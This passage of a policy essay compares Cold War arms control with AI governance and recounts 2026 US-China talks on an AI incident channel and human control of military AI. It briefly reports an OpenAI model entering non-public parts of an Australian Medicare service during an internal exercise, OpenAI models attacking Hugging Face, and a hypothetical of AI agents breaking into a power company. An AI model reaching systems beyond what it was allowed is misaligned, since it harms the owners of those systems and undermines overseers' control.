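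The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference, and had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people to develop and produce the banned weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

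The Chemical Weapons Convention has permanent inspectors who visit weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants. This shows that inspectors can work inside a large civilian industry, as they would have to with AI. But they could not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, declared a stockpile and kept using chemical weapons. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that Bashar al-Assad faced little punishment for killing civilians with them. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. The right to search a hidden data centre might also go unused if governments feared a diplomatic quarrel or a similar demand in return.

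Inspections are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules, but only two other major arms control or non-proliferation agreements with them since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which its members have abandoned.

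### Did any agreement stop something the United States wanted?

In 1986 the political scientist Ted Greenwood argued that no arms control agreement had held back a technological change that the United States wanted at the time and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. Tomasik quotes this claim in his essay on AI arms races. Greenwood allowed one possible exception for the Soviet Union, the 1979 SALT II treaty's limit on how many separately aimed warheads an existing missile could carry.

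The claim fits the ban on biological weapons well. President Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty, partly because they had little military use. The 1963 test ban let weapons designers continue testing underground. It probably helped end Project Orion, an American plan to propel spacecraft with nuclear explosions, but Orion was already losing support.

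The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002, exposes a weakness in Greenwood's wording. Those defences worked poorly at first, so the United States gave up little by signing. By the late 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test defences in space, but Congress held it to a strict reading of the treaty. Greenwood's claim leaves out this later restraint because it covers only what the United States wanted when it signed. A treaty can be most valuable for what it prevents later, when a government has changed its mind.

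The strongest counterexamples came after Greenwood made his claim. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed modern ground-launched missiles it had already stationed in Europe. According to Tomasik, Greenwood replied in 1990 that this was arguably more significant but only stopped one use of known technology. Still, the treaty did restrain the United States, which tested a missile of the forbidden kind 16 days after leaving the treaty on August 2, 2019.

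Chemical weapons are a weaker counterexample. The United States began making a new type in 1987 and agreed with the Soviet Union in 1990 to stop, but by then the programme was already in trouble because two American chemical companies had refused to sell the Army an ingredient. It is one of the few cases in which companies' refusal to supply a weapons programme and an agreement between states both worked against it.

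A narrower version of Greenwood's claim still holds. Great powers have accepted limits on weapons they knew how to build, but they have rarely stopped themselves from learning how to build better ones. This record is discouraging for a halt to AI research, but less so for limits on particular military uses, which resemble the INF Treaty, or for pacing, which lets research continue.

### Races against imaginary rivals

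American scientists urged their government to build the atomic bomb mainly because they were certain that German scientists were working on one. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The weapon that this fear helped to create remained after Germany was defeated.

In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 with the help of satellite photographs, and the true number was four. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a build-up that the mistaken forecast had helped to justify.

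The Soviet biological weapons programme was based partly on a similar error. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped its own programme, but without inspections it could not convincingly show this.

Officials can also underestimate a rival. One American war plan of the 1940s assumed that the nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Franck's committee had predicted more accurately that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This false confidence made American officials less interested in international control, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it also made them less eager to attack Soviet facilities first. A more accurate estimate of a rival's AI could therefore encourage either an agreement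 or a strike, depending on what else governments had prepared.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The best parallel is between AI chips and uranium. Franck's committee suggested either rationing ore or accounting for every pound mined, and proposals for a register of chips follow the same logic. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it usable in power stations but not in bombs, and this later proved technically impossible. An AI treaty that depended on unproven chip security could fail for a similar reason.

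AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in other ways. Governments owned early nuclear technology and had few civilian uses for it, while companies build most advanced AI and earn a great deal from it. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium to build the weapon, but someone who copies a model can run it on ordinary data-centre chips. American aircraft detected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, but no comparable signal reveals that a laboratory has trained a dangerous model. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that physically destructive technologies have sometimes led to binding treaties, while measures against cyberthreats remain unfinished.

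Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. That makes it harder for either side to decide it has enough. But they also think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

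Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are pessimistic about arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, and there is plenty of historical evidence for their view. States have found it easiest to give up weapons they did not much want. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale where nobody could inspect it, and both the United States and Russia have left treaties that no longer suited them. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

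Scharre and Lamberth (2022) are more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states may be able to agree on specific limits. Partial and temporary success can be valuable. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 30, while Amodei hopes pacing will gain one or two years.

History gives more reason to hope for narrow limits on AI than for a worldwide halt, and even narrow limits may come too late. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the 1963 nuclear test ban in under two weeks of talks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three. They could move that quickly because their diplomats and scientists had already spent five years arguing about what a ban should cover and how to check it.

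## How far rival governments have agreed on AI

Governments have been negotiating about the dangers of advanced AI for only about three years. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Three more summits followed. China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, which China did sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China joined more than 80 countries in endorsing a declaration. All four texts are voluntary, and the later ones focus less on catastrophic harm than the first.

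The few binding rules on AI do not cover military uses. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first international AI treaty. It protects human rights and democracy but does not apply to national defence. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. The European Union's AI Act binds companies across 27 countries and also exempts military systems.

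The clearest promise on AI between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. Meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning otherwise, and neither can check that the other is keeping it. But both included it in their own accounts of the meeting, so each can hold the other to it.

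### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes the talks as covering AI's risks and how to govern it globally. The two governments then held no official AI talks for two years, though experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution continued the unofficial discussions they had begun in 2019.

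Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the official talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. This time, trade negotiators took charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable way to communicate, but the talks would probably lean towards trade matters such as export controls. That could be a problem for safety, because a negotiator who can trade a promise about AI incidents for cheaper chips or soybeans has a reason to withhold it.

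Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI.

The talks took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng, said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

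In public, Trump was much less interested in rules. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On the morning of September 24 he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that AI development must always remain under human control.

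The summit still produced two results that both governments announced, an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described the same dialogue and channel. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

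### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries differ.

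Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier, and the meeting left the chip dispute unresolved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport and Trump's assurance that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge.

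The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump, speaking to the wider summit the same day, opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", again meaning AI in general, but described no specific mechanism. Trump can consistently oppose rules made by a large international body and still want a private arrangement with Xi.

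The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a television interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimal protections, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump's recollection of a shared opinion gives neither government anything to comply with.

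The next day, Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

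Xinhua did not mention military decisions in its account of the meeting. Xi's call for human control over AI is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi had made the same call in Washington two months earlier, when nobody announced a military agreement. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons is firmer because both governments stated it.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
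| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Not listed in September |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump says both leaders favour them | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Only a general call for human control of AI |

The first two rows are promises to talk. The others are statements by American officials that Beijing has not, in these accounts, repeated.

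On the same day, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that at a press conference after his return, Trump offered few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

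### What would human involvement require?

In the same interview, Bessent said both that people must be involved in "any" military decision AI makes and that AI must not act alone in "major" military actions. The "any" version of the agreement would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the "major" version might cover only the order to begin an attack, after which thousands of drones could choose their own targets.

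The word "involved" is equally vague. American officers approved the targets the Maven system helped select in Iran, so those strikes would satisfy either version. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer can meet that standard by launching a weapon that later picks its own target. If Bessent meant "any" literally, his agreement would be stricter than the American military's rule, and he gave no sign that the rule was about to change.

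The Trump administration had also spent most of the year punishing Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit in its contract. The administration is at least consistent in holding that governments, not suppliers, should set such limits. But the president had promised Xi that people would make these decisions, and he could have promised an American company the same without giving up much.

### The undefined parts of the incident channel

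The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. But they have not published a definition of an incident, said who will staff the channel or explained what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, they had also not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

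A recent accident shows the problem of definition. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might reasonably suspect American spies. American officials might consider the intrusion too minor to report, or might not yet know about it.

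Open-weight models pose an even harder problem. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. But if criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital, the developer and the Chinese government may learn of the attack from the news. It is unclear whether China would be expected to report that incident, or what useful information it could give the United States.

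In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war, and to do what it could to make the weapon harmless. A similar agreement for AI could require a country to give notice whenever one of its models gets into another country's government, military or power systems without permission, and to shut the model down.

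In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

### Wider talks on military AI

Three international conferences on responsible military AI have attracted fewer commitments from the great powers each time.

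| Conference | Countries endorsing its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 | No | No |

None of these texts is binding. In Spain, the Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The United States launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

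The United Nations has hosted talks on autonomous weapons since 2014, under a treaty that restricts particularly harmful conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The draft that negotiators have discussed in recent years would require states to keep enough human judgment and control over such weapons to comply with the laws of war. The expert group conducting the talks had until 2026 to finish. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the same year, but none is in force.

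Most governments want an international agreement on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress toward one, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed. American officials have generally argued that the existing laws of war are enough.

China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it has proposed a very narrow definition of them. Among other conditions, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still build nearly everything it plans to.

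The large majority at the UN therefore means less than its size suggests, because countries that do not build advanced military AI give up little by agreeing to limits on it. They can also create a norm that embarrasses countries that refuse, and such norms have sometimes spread, but the countries whose conduct matters most here have so far refused despite the embarrassment.

### China's proposals and the countries in between

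China has offered more plans for the global governance of AI than the United States has. It published a general initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China launched it a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai where Xi Jinping also called for shared rules and technical standards. The organisation began with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

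According to Roytburg, China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. That aim differs from slowing a race. A country without advanced models has good reason to join a body that might help it get them, whatever it thinks about superintelligence, so membership is weak evidence of support for limits on the most capable systems. China has not offered to stop developing such systems itself.

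Pakistan, a founding member, expressed the same priority at a UN Security Council session on September 23. Its foreign minister wanted people to keep control over AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The complaint applies to American chip controls and could apply equally to a halt, which would leave poorer countries using whatever models already existed. Supporters of a halt or a shared project will need to address these governments' concerns, because if only rich countries accept an agreement, developers could still build data centres in many other countries.

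At the same session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to start with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He suggested that they then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a worldwide alert system. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's models attacked his company earlier in the year, his team couldn't use closed American models for defence because of their safeguards, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

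The UN has a scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which can report on risks but cannot impose limits. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

### Does the channel slow the race?

The September announcements do not limit what either country may build. Trump said "whoever wins with AI wins" in the same month that he agreed to the channel. Bessent, who is responsible for the dialogue, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI as a way to compete.

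The history of hotlines also supports the sceptics. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold by the mid-1980s. China has also declined to use such lines when relations were bad. It suspended several military channels in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that is part of the trade talks could also close the next time those talks fail.

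Hopeful observers mostly claim only that talks can limit the dangers of rivalry. Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, argues in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that China and the United States should build AI safety together. She accepts that dialogue will not end strategic competition, but thinks it can help the two countries manage shared risks and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis. She is encouraged that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss safety evaluation and responsible deployment in public. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

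The 1963 hotline supports this smaller claim. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the United States sent aircraft towards it while Soviet warships were nearby. The hotline had not ended the arms race, but President Johnson used it to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, so the Soviet leaders did not have to guess.

A warning is less reassuring if an attacker would be likely to send one too. Suppose AI agents from another country have broken into a power company, and officials think there is a 40% chance that the break-in was deliberate. If an innocent government would send a warning 90% of the time and an attacker would fake one 30% of the time, receiving a warning should lower the officials' estimate to about 18%. If attackers sent warnings as often as innocent governments, the estimate should stay at 40%. An honest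 government should include evidence that is hard to fake, such as the model's activity logs or proof that the developer has shut it down.

With the same figures, silence from the other government raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 82%. That inference would be dangerous if the other government was silent only because it had not heard from its own company. The channel could make a misunderstanding worse unless developers have to report incidents to their governments quickly and each government knows how well informed the other is likely to be.

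The channel might also affect the race indirectly. A government that does not fear its own AI has little reason to hold back, but regular reports of models escaping control might change its mind, especially if it had to write the reports itself. The channel could also speed up the race, because leaders who trust it to contain accidents may feel safer going faster.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel more useful, without either side slowing down, by publishing a definition of an incident and having officials rehearse an alert. Better evidence for the hopeful view would come later, if one government reported an embarrassing failure before the other noticed it.
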